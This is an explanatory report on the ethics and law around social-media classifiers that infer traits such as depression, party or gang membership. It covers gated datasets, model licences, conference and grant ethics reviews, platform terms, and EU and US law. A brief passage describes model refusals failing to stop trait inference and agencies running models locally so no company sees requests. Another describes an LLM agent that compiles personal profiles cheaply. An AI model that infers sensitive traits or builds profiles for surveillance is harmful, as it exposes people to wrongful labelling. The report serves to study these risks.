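Researchers choose what to label, whose funding to accept, and whether to release the account data, the code or the trained classifier, but they cannot control who reads the published paper. After a release, they depend on other people to respect their terms, so earlier choices usually offer more protection.

### Labelling posts, groups or declared traits

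Researchers studying how people write about depression may not need to decide who is depressed. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) had a language model mark which of eight emotions, such as hopelessness and loneliness, each Reddit post expressed. They gave each post a severity score, the weighted sum of its emotions, and compared forums. About 43% of posts in a depression forum scored as severe, compared with about 3% in an anxiety forum.

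Labelling posts rather than people needs no enforcement, because the researchers never make a list of depressed people that anyone could demand. But Gulino and Petrucci publish their prompt and weights, so anyone could score all of one person's posts and take the average. Combining posts can also make a label more accurate. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess Reddit users' party, combining its most confident guesses across forums gave an F1 score of 0.799, compared with 0.606 when it used only what a user had written in a single non-political forum. Labelling posts therefore protects the studied users much better than it protects people classified later.

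Researchers can also use traits that people have stated themselves. In *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics*, Smith, Gilsbach and colleagues (2026) studied how political talk enters everyday online spaces, using a panel of about 1.2 million Twitter users linked to American voter records. Northeastern University's ethics board approved the way they identified the panel. The linking began with about 400 million accounts and 300 million voter records. An account matched a record if the first name, last name and city or state agreed, and no other account had the same name without a location. The team did not infer missing names or places, so anyone who used a nickname was left out.

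Smith and colleagues then sorted the accounts that panel members followed into 150 groups with similar followers, and named the groups by hand, with names such as "Wisconsin Media Accounts" and "Progressive Liberals". The labels describe groups of followed accounts, not the panel members, who are only the audience. But a published list of the accounts in "Progressive Liberals" would still label each account on it.

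Smith and colleagues acknowledge that careless use of official categories, such as those in voter records, can do harm. They also warn that the panel may exclude marginalised people who cannot share their real name and location online. An earlier paper on the panel, *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021), describes another risk, re-identification. To reduce it, Pathak and colleagues printed only single, common phrases from users' profile descriptions. Both teams received the voter records under an agreement that forbids them to share identifiable data about the panel.

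The study still relied on some inference. Pathak and colleagues explain that some of the race data are estimates, because many states do not require voters to give their race. They put the accuracy of the linking at over 90%, so up to one account in ten could be linked to the wrong person's record. Such errors matter little in an average over thousands of people, but they could matter a great deal to someone the police looked up individually. The police could not get the panel under the agreement, but they could repeat the matching with a voter file and a set of profiles.

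Limiting research to traits that people have declared also stops protecting people once someone trains a classifier on those traits. The users of #ActuallyAutistic had said publicly that they were autistic, but the resulting classifier could label people who had not disclosed whether they were.

### Funders, partners and the dual-use checklist

Researchers who accept a security agency's money may have to accept its terms. The Night Fury contract let the Department of Homeland Security use the project's data in its operations. A university can refuse such a term or agree to deliver only totals, and its contracts office can enforce the signed agreement. If the university refuses, the agency can fund another university or a company instead, so a refusal works best when few others have the necessary skill.

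Kaffee and colleagues also asked the language researchers in their survey how they prevent misuse of their work. The 23-question survey ran from April to June 2022, and they advertised it on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 participants, 48 completed it, and 62.5% of those worked in academia. The most common precaution, reported by 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Respondents mostly discussed misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, although harms are often clearer once the software exists.

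Based on the answers, Kaffee and colleagues proposed a checklist of eight questions for researchers:

- Did they state the intended use of what they made?
- Could companies or government institutions use it for surveillance?
- Could it have military uses?
- Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
- Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example through disinformation?
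- Did they use their institution's or other resources to limit misuse?
- Has their institution given them ethics training that covered misuse?
- Did their ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it?

The question about surveillance covers more than Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use, which excludes harm that those in power consider justified. It would have applied to the gang classifier, whose makers would have had to answer yes. But a researcher can answer yes and still publish, and the list doesn't require an estimate of how many people a classifier would wrongly flag. The last question also relies on a board to consider later misuse, which American boards have reason to think is outside their job.

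### A gated dataset

The list of labelled accounts is often the most sensitive thing a team holds. The University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* shows how a team can share such a list without publishing it. The dataset uses a 2015 archive of Reddit to collect posts from across the site by 11,129 people who had posted in a forum for suicidal users and an equal number who had not. Experts rated the suicide risk of 245 people from the forum on a four-point scale, and crowdworkers rated 621.

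The university's ethics board classed the dataset as exempt, so the researchers could have imposed fewer conditions, but they set up a committee with the American Association of Suicidology. The lead researcher, Philip Resnik, sits on it with four people chosen by or affiliated with the association. Three of the five members review each request for the data. Applicants must show that an ethics board or equivalent panel has approved their project; a supervisor's approval is not enough.

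Successful applicants must then follow rules on how they use the data. *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, written for a 2024 research competition with data from Maryland, describes an agreement to use the data only for the competition and to protect the users' privacy. Another team in the competition kept the data in storage that only its members could open and used only models it could download, which avoided sending the posts to an AI company (*Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization*, 2024).

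Other groups that hold such data impose similar terms. Georgetown IR Lab offers posts by 9,210 Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with depression, and forbids researchers to contact the users or try to identify them. Access to *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a dataset on suicide risk in Chinese group chats, requires identification, proof of employment and a signed agreement.

The committee can refuse access to a police force, but it has little control over a copy once an approved researcher has it. It can act on a breach only after learning of it. For example, a contractor might get access through a university partner, or an officer might persuade a researcher to run a search. The arrangement is also fairly fragile, because either Resnik or the association can end it at any time.

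The Maryland files replace usernames with codes but include an ID for each post. If these are Reddit's own IDs, anyone with the files could look up a post that is still online and see who wrote it. An agency could also list the people who post on the forum without using the files, because the forum is public. It would lack the expert ratings, but similar data are available elsewhere without access restrictions. Baselight, a data-sharing site, lists a file of labelled posts by 500 Reddit users for research on suicide, under terms that let anyone copy it for any purpose.

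A secure enclave, a protected computer system that researchers work inside, gives the data holder more control. MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021) ran a competition in which teams worked entirely inside an enclave on donated tweets, some from people who had attempted suicide. The holder can stop users from taking the posts away, but would also have to keep the trained models inside to protect people classified later.

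### Code, model weights and licences

A classifier's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can usually run the classifier without training it again. A team can keep the weights on its own computers, give them to approved researchers, or publish them. A team that withholds the weights can enforce that restriction itself, but a contractor can still train a new classifier from a sufficiently detailed paper, more easily if the code is public. Once the weights are public, the team cannot recall every copy, and the same is true of the data behind the autism models.

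Teams that do publish can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, adapted the licence for its language model BLOOM into one for general use. Users may not generate or spread information for "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes". One example in the clause is predicting that someone will commit a crime, including by "text profiling", which is very close to how police would use a gang classifier. Another clause forbids uses that harm people on the basis of "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics", so it could also cover an employer who screens applicants for depression.

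Under the licence, anyone who shares the model, or a new model trained to imitate it, must pass on the same restrictions. However, the licence does not cover the training data, and people who share the accompanying code do not have to pass on the restrictions. A police contractor could therefore probably take the code, collect data from new accounts and train a new classifier without breaking the terms.

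The licence holder, usually the research team or its university, has to discover a violation and act on it. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, write that tools for doing so are "severely lacking", and that small academic teams may struggle to find out how others use their work. Of the nearly 650,000 models with a licence they found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 12.1% had licences that restricted uses and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Apache 2.0, a popular open-source licence, does not legally allow restrictions on use. A researcher who published a gang classifier under Apache 2.0 would give the police permission to use it.

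Courts might not enforce the restrictions even against a known violator. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many are probably unenforceable. Such licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author, but model weights are produced by an algorithm. Often the accused user will not have entered into a valid contract either. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban misuse directly. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the licences as having some value as statements of ethical commitments but as insufficient on their own. That seems right for police use, because an explicit ban may lead a cautious contractor to avoid a model but poses little legal risk to one determined to use it.

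Broad bans can also stop work that the people who wrote the licence would welcome. The law enforcement clause has no exception for a detective looking for trafficking victims. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, an online discussion of an earlier version, a researcher objected to a rule requiring users to disclose machine-written text because it affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary writing. A research-only licence does not have to list every forbidden use. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), McDuff and colleagues report that a version of AI Pubs, a licence available to authors at a major AI conference, permits only research.

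### When a written instruction can replace the classifier

An agency that cannot get a classifier may be able to describe the label to a general-purpose language model instead. *Polarization by Default* (2026) prints a short prompt that tells a model to read a user's biography and posts and report the user's gender, political leaning and ethnic minority status. An analyst could easily add "gang member" as another label.

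Recent studies compare models given only an instruction with classifiers trained on labelled examples. The scores are F1, and each row uses different data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| What the program had to identify | Language model with an instruction | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Author's party, from a Debate.org text | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| Author's party, from comments in one Reddit forum | 0.624 | 0.579 |
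| Anxiety, from a Reddit post | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| Emotions linked to depression, from a Reddit post | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the last from Gulino and Petrucci. The anxiety scores are from Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*. They treated a post as showing anxiety if it came from an anxiety forum, and 69.3% of those posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted such words, the models' scores fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. The drop was smallest for a large commercial model given only an instruction and largest for a smaller model they had trained for the task. The commercial model may therefore work better than the smaller one on people who have never named their condition, whom an unwanted label would harm most.

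AI companies can have their models refuse such requests. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) states that language models are trained not to infer legally protected traits, though it finds that simple classifiers can often infer traits such as gender and country of origin better than a naive guess. Refusals did not prevent Lee and colleagues' study of political party, in which GPT-4o gave a properly formatted answer for at least 96% of the texts. An agency can also run a model on its own computers, as Gulino and Petrucci did, so that no company sees the request.

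A model can also find the posts itself. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a few details, typically a name and an affiliation, and searches public sources for more. It compiled a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, and over 90% of its facts were correct. The attack is better suited to people with a public professional life than to teenagers who post under nicknames.

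None of these studies tested labels such as "gang member" or "extremist", which may depend more on local knowledge. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which tested how well models sort violent attacks by type, suggests that training still helps with some labels. For bombings, a general-purpose model scored 0.95 and the best trained model 0.96. For attacks that human coders had filed as "Unknown", the general-purpose models, which had no examples of when the coders used that category, scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the best trained model reached 0.65. A model told to answer "unknown" about someone whose gang membership is doubtful might also fail to do so when a careful person would.

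Researchers therefore do little to protect people classified later by withholding a classifier of political party or depression. They could do more by withholding a gang classifier, especially if they also keep the labelled accounts and the local experts' notes private, since those contain the knowledge that a general-purpose model is most likely to lack.

### The cost to checking and to helpful uses

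The same accounts would also let someone measure a tool's errors. If a police force writes an instruction for a language model and has nothing to test it on, neither the force nor a court or journalist will know how many people the model flags wrongly. Researchers could keep the accounts private but test other people's models on them and publish the error rates. They would have to think carefully before doing this for the police, because a good result might encourage an agency to use the model.

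Replication also needs a stable copy of the model. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) reports that an earlier GPT-4 result could not be repeated exactly because the model was no longer available. A university that keeps its own classifier under restricted access can preserve it for auditors.

Restrictions can slow down work meant to help the people labelled. MacAvaney and colleagues write that obstacles to sharing data hamper progress on language technology for mental health. The University of Maryland's dataset is an example of what sharing can achieve. It came out of what the university believes was the first demonstration that clinicians can reliably assess suicide risk from social media posts. Controlled access is a reasonable compromise for data like these, because it adds only some paperwork and delay for honest researchers and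 prevents at least the casual misuse that an open download would allow.

Some helpful research does not need labels for people. Maryland Today's *16,648 Reasons to Live* describes Resnik's study of what more than 16,000 Reddit users said had kept them from suicide. Their reasons included family, faith, raising a kitten and wanting to see how "Game of Thrones" would end. Clinicians could use a list of such reasons with patients without knowing who wrote them.

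## Checks outside the ethics board: publishers, funders, platforms and law

An American ethics board may have to ignore what happens after a classifier leaves the university, but other bodies can intervene. A conference can refuse the paper, a funder can withhold money, a platform can cut off the data, and a regulator can order someone to stop using the classifier. Only some of them still have any power once the police start using it.

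### Conference ethics reviews

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the large ones run their own ethics reviews. Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, researchers who build a dataset from real people's data should get explicit consent or explain why they could not. Surveillance "should not be used to predict protected categories" or to endanger anyone's well-being, and models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users. Unlike the Common Rule, the NeurIPS code applies to public data and covers later uses.

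The review procedure is less strict than the code. According to NeurIPS (2026), a paper goes to ethics reviewers mainly when someone on the programme committee flags it. The reviewers describe the risks and recommend changes, but the programme committee makes the decision and rejects papers on ethical grounds only for gross violations.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the results. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight did. It rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the changes in time. The organisers also list "police profiling" among the harmful applications that some papers promoted uncritically.

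Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. NeurIPS had two independent committees assess 882 submissions. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 were on both lists. To find papers that reviewers had missed, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords, and NeurIPS (2022) did the same with terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". That search would have found the gang paper, which lists surveillance as a purpose, but it might miss a paper that describes the same tool as a contribution to community safety.

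NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged only 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.77%) for ethics review. Of the 395 flagged papers in the main track, 76 raised concerns about inappropriate applications.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on classifying text, asks authors more specific questions in the checklist for ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to these conferences. The questions include whether authors have discussed risks such as surveillance, and whether people reported their own characteristics or the researchers inferred them. The ACL also warns authors that approval from an ethics board does not excuse them from discussing their work's effect on society. But they may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection.

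Reviewers or editors can flag a paper for a fuller ethics review, but *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) lists "criminality prediction" among the high-stakes subjects that do not automatically require one. The guidelines were meant to reduce the large number of unnecessary flags, many of which came with no explanation. This is a reasonable way to manage the workload, but it means that whether a paper on a gang classifier gets a fuller review depends on the judgement of whoever reviews it.

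The ACL's guidance is also inconsistent about later harm. The ACL Ethics Committee advises conferences to tell ethics chairs not to review "future uses beyond what authors discuss". The gang researchers discussed police use, so a chair could have considered it, but authors who didn't mention the police would have given the chair less to review. Yet ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* include a sample review that considers harm to people classified later, by a system that could "out" LGBTQIA people or wrongly label others as LGBTQIA. The reviewer in the sample sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. That promise would still let them publish the method.

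ACL conferences sometimes reject papers on ethical grounds. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists 262 flagged papers for the 2025 annual meeting, of which 154 received an ethics review. Ten were rejected on ethical grounds, 36 were conditionally accepted, and 92 had only minor problems or none. At the European chapter's 2026 conference, reviewers examined 49 papers, and the chairs recorded no rejections or conditional acceptances. The chair was unsure of those two counts and noted that some editors might have considered the ethics reviews in their own decisions.

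Conference reviewers can improve a paper and persuade its authors to withhold a model, but they cannot prevent the police from obtaining the method, because a rejected author can submit the same paper elsewhere or post it online.

### The Harrisburg announcement

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". The university intended the software to help law enforcement. One of the researchers, Jonathan Korn, was a former New York police officer. The university withdrew the press release after harsh criticism. In June it issued an identical one and said that the publisher Springer would include the paper on the software in a book series.

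Even if the claim were true, 80% accuracy would be far too low for screening the public. If 1% of a city's residents were criminals, however the researchers defined the term, and the software correctly classified 80% of criminals and 80% of everyone else, only about 4% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter asking Springer to pull the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. The coalition argued that such data are distorted because the legal system treats people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations. A classifier trained on photographs of convicted people may learn whom the police arrest and courts convict rather than who commits crimes. VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures* reported that more than 1,000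 people had signed. MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias* later reported that 1,700 academics had signed.

Springer announced on 23 June that it would not publish the paper. Two days later, it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. The series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, after peer review, and had told the authors on 22 June. If these dates are right, the editor made the decision before the letter gained attention in the press, but may still have known about the criticism in May. Springer kept the reviewers' reasons confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers objected to the science, the ethics or both.

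The letter aimed to do more than stop one paper. Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote it, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) that "race science" kept reappearing because publishers kept publishing it. The signatories planned to keep pressing their other demands. Harrisburg also took down its second press release, saying the researchers were updating the paper.

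The *Journal of Big Data* did publish a similar paper that year, in which Hashemi and Hall described detecting "criminal tendency" from photographs of faces. They later retracted it, saying they had not asked their ethics committee to approve a study using human biometric data. The retraction notice does not mention the people the method might later label as criminals. Committee approval would have removed that reason for retraction without making the method any less dangerous.

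### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers have usually finished the classifier by the time their paper reaches a conference. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review tries to intervene before they start. Researchers applying for certain grants must describe the harm their project could do to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design will reduce that harm. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain that they tied the review to grants because most AI research at Stanford went ahead without ethics board review, but researchers were often looking for funding.

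The process has four steps:

1. Researchers submit the statement with their grant proposal.
2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it wants to support on their merits.
3. At least two panel members from different fields read each chosen proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. If they are worried, they ask the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
4. The panel sends its recommendation to the programme, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

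The instructions tell applicants to consider what happens when "a company outside of your control decides to replicate" their work. Gang researchers would have had to answer this question before collecting any accounts.

In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones for a response, and eventually supported all 41. The review's founders surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and 23 replied. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so those at other universities may be less enthusiastic.

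One of the first-year projects analysed satellite images and similar data to support sustainability. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data to train their own. The panel replied that naming the danger did not address it, and asked how the team would guarantee that nobody used its models maliciously. Researchers building a classifier of people could sensibly be asked the same question, though few could honestly offer a guarantee.

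By 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the projects and erosion of privacy in 45%. The call for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required a one-page statement and listed the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. Applications were due in August 2026, and the institute expected to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000.

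Because the panel can ask for changes before anyone builds the classifier, it can protect people whom an ethics board would ignore. But it has no authority over a team funded elsewhere, as the gang researchers were by the Justice Department. It has also rarely, if ever, had to reject a proposal. That may mean its advice works, or that researchers with the most troubling projects look for other funders.

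### The European Union's funding checks

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, applies a comparable check to a far larger budget. Applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) has a section on AI and treats "potential misuse of results" as an issue for all subjects. The Commission's examples of misuse have included surveillance tools that could curtail civil liberties and profiling that could stigmatise people. The University of Zurich's *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025) explains that the ethics check is separate from the judgement of a proposal's scientific quality and comes after it.

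Two ethics experts screen every shortlisted proposal that Commission staff have not already cleared or sent straight to a fuller assessment. According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), they can require an independent ethics adviser or board, set reporting duties, recommend checks during the project, and refer difficult cases for a fuller assessment. The slide set *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* notes that a separate security screening handles misuse "from the security perspective". A tool for finding extremists could raise both ethics and security concerns, since terrorists might learn from it how to avoid detection and governments might use it against their critics.

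These checks do not stop the EU from funding police technology. CounteR, a project to detect radicalisation, began in May 2021 with money from Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe. According to the Latvian State Police (2021), it involved 19 organisations from 11 member states, along with six law enforcement agencies. *A new platform to help prevent terrorist attacks*, on the EU's research database CORDIS, presents the project as a community policing tool that would give early warnings and predict "critical areas such as communities".

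The technical work covered individuals as well as communities. A later project summary on CORDIS refers to the "radicalisation level of an individual given their social network dynamics", and to software that labels people or groups in a network and collects social media posts. This is close to the aim of Night Fury in the United States.

Unlike Night Fury, CounteR had a part of the project devoted to privacy and ethics. It set rules on collecting as little data as possible and anonymising them, and required an assessment of whether the project's interest in the data outweighed the interests of the people concerned. These measures protect the people whose posts trained the software more than they protect anyone the police later use it on.

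When CounteR ended in April 2024, Imagga, one of its partners, described the result mainly as a detector of content. Imagga's *Horizon Europe-funded Project Completes Three-Year Mission to Combat Radicalization* (2024) says the platform worked in 12 languages and could help police, internet providers and social media companies find radical material. But as with HateLab's classifiers, labels on posts can still lead an investigator to the people who wrote the posts. CORDIS also describes an earlier EU-funded tool, INSIKT, for finding terrorist propaganda and "covert radicalization" on social media. Its developers planned to test it with four European police agencies.

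### Platform terms

A platform can set conditions on its data that apply to both researchers and police contractors. X's developer rules, many of which date from when it was called Twitter, forbid using its data to help public bodies monitor users "for surveillance purposes", for example by tracking individuals or protests. In 2025, the rules also barred developers from inferring or storing sensitive information about individual users, including their health, political affiliation, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, or alleged or actual crimes. Developers could analyse these topics in aggregate if they stored no personal data.

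Read literally, this rule forbids classifiers that label named accounts as depressed or Republican. It is less clear whether it forbids a gang classifier, since belonging to a gang is not always a crime, but a tool meant for police surveillance would break the other rule. In June 2025 X also banned the use of its posts to train large general-purpose AI models, but that ban would not cover a small classifier.

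Meta's platform terms forbid developers from using its data to "perform, facilitate, or provide tools for surveillance", which includes processing data about people or groups for law enforcement. They also forbid using the data to decide whether someone is eligible for a job, insurance or credit. These terms would allow a researcher to study depression but would stop an insurer from using the resulting labels to decide whom to cover.

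Platforms enforce their terms by cutting off access or going to court, usually after somebody else has uncovered the problem. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union published records showing that the company Geofeedia had marketed its monitoring software to police as a way to follow protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then restricted Geofeedia's access to their data. Twitter was less strict with Dataminr. It stopped the company from serving intelligence agencies that year, but Dataminr kept sending the police alerts based on tweets.

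Companies can also avoid the terms by scraping, or copying pages automatically without using the platform's official data service. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, a surveillance company, alleging that it had used tens of thousands of fake accounts to scrape the profiles of more than 600,000 Facebook users. But in January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in a case about another company, Bright Data, finding that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. In 2025 US immigration authorities planned to monitor Facebook and X, despite both platforms' bans on surveillance.

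Platform terms therefore restrict careful universities more than determined contractors. A platform could also change its terms at any time, and people who are wrongly labelled generally have no right to enforce them.

### The EU AI Act

Laws can go further by forbidding the use of a classifier no matter who built it or how they got the data. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone by automatically processing their personal data, which is what a classifier of social media accounts does. The Harrisburg software would almost certainly fall under this ban.

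The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Police investigating a shooting could therefore use software to examine a suspect's posts, but could not predict which teenagers will shoot somebody from a score based only on slang and emoji. A gang classifier falls between these cases because "gang member" describes a person now and is not strictly a prediction. If officers treat the label as a forecast of crime, the ban should apply, but a police force could argue that it only uses the label to decide whose profile to read.

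Other police uses count as "high-risk", meaning legal but regulated. They include profiling people while detecting or investigating crimes, and assessing someone's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling. The provider of such a system must test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A police force must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The force also registers the system, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal left the ban on predicting crime in place.

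The Act does not cover AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. A European university could train a gang classifier, measure its errors and publish the results without having to comply with the Act.

The exemption ends when a police force starts using the classifier in its work. Someone must then take on the provider's duties, possibly the force itself if it has turned a research program to police use. The Act also regulates testing under real conditions, such as the operational trials planned for Night Fury's second year. People must normally consent to such tests. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its results may harm the people tested, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.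 An American university that ran its classifier on live accounts for a police partner would have no equivalent duty under the Common Rule if its board found that the work involved no human subjects.

Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, which can include systems that label people "extremist".

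### Inferred traits in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to researchers as soon as they collect an identifiable person's posts. Unless an exception applies, it forbids processing certain sensitive data, including data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. The EU's highest court has largely settled whether an inferred label counts as sensitive data, while ethics boards in the United States can struggle to decide whether such a label is private information.

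In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, and the authorities would publish some of this information online. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it.

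A classifier of depression or sexual orientation is built to make this kind of deduction, so it is difficult to argue that its labels are ordinary data. However, the inference in the Lithuanian case was unusually reliable, and a tweet about sleeping badly is much weaker evidence of depression. The court partly addressed this problem in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, saying that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A person wrongly labelled as depressed should therefore have the same protection as someone who is depressed. "Gang member" is not on the list of sensitive traits, though separate restrictions on data about criminal offences may cover it.

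One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". Someone who writes in a public profile that they are autistic has probably done so, but a user whose writing merely resembles that of autistic people has not. In the Meta case, the court required that the person had clearly chosen to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. In October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it also held that his mentioning his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising. By the same logic, users of #ActuallyAutistic did not give everyone permission to search the rest of their posts for signs of autism.

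Another exception lets researchers process sensitive data for scientific purposes if EU or national law provides for it and they take safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. They can also skip notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing information about the study. These rules make large classification studies possible in Europe without consent. But the exception covers only the research, so an employer who obtains the finished classifier would need a separate legal basis to run it on applicants.

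The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would also change the GDPR. It would define scientific research broadly and add an exception for sensitive data that remain in the development or operation of AI, provided developers try to avoid collecting such data. That exception would not help someone who builds a classifier to infer a sensitive trait. A leaked draft went much further. It would have limited the protection for sensitive data to data that reveal such traits directly, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

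### Separate rules for the police

The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR when police forces in the EU investigate crime. Police may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if a law allows it, someone's vital interests are at stake, or the person has manifestly made the data public. The directive also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data. A force that took over CounteR's software would need a basis in police law, because the project's own assessment of its interests would not be enough.

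The directive generally forbids fully automated decisions that have a serious adverse effect on someone, unless a law authorises them and provides for human intervention. This rule does not apply when a classifier gives an officer a list of accounts and the officer makes the decision, even if the officer almost always agrees with the software. People can ask the police what data they hold, but a force may refuse to say if the answer would obstruct an investigation. They can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. This offers some protection, but few people will ask about a label they do not suspect exists.

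### The contrast with the United States

The United States has no general federal data protection law and no national ban on predicting crime from profiles. The Privacy Act of 1974 stops federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, but makes an exception for records within the scope of authorised law enforcement. An agency that classifies its critics from their social media activity is likely to rely on that exception. Under White House guidance from April 2025, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it. This category generally includes tools that assess individuals for law enforcement. Agencies can waive the requirements, and the guidance does not bind local police.

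Some states offer more protection. California's privacy law treats inferences about a consumer as personal information, but it applies to businesses, not the police, and excludes much of what people have made public. The state's gang database rules are more relevant to police use. After problems with the CalGang database, California required police to notify people before adding them to a shared gang database, unless notice would compromise an investigation, and let them contest the label in court. These rules apply whether a label came from an officer's notes or a university's software, but they would not apply if officers ran a classifier and did not share the list.

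### Which checks reach people classified later

Conference review has little force after publication, and the grant reviews at Stanford and in the EU have little force after the project ends. Both kinds of review can still help people who are classified later by changing what researchers build or release. Platform terms keep their force longer, but only while the police or their contractors need the platform's cooperation.

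| Check | What sets it off | What it can do once police use the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conference ethics review | A reviewer flags the paper | Almost nothing |
| Stanford's review | A researcher applies for a grant | Almost nothing |
| EU funding check | A proposal reaches the shortlist | Little after the project ends |
| Platform terms | A developer uses the platform's data | Cut off access, if the platform finds out |
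| EU AI Act | Someone sells the system or puts it to use | Ban it or impose conditions |
| EU data protection law | Someone processes personal data | Limit each use and let people complain |
| California's gang database rules | Police share a gang label | Require notice and allow a challenge |

The last three checks apply to labelling someone or using the label, so they can protect a person who was never in a study. They mostly work without that person's knowledge. California's rules are the exception, because the police normally have to send the person a letter.
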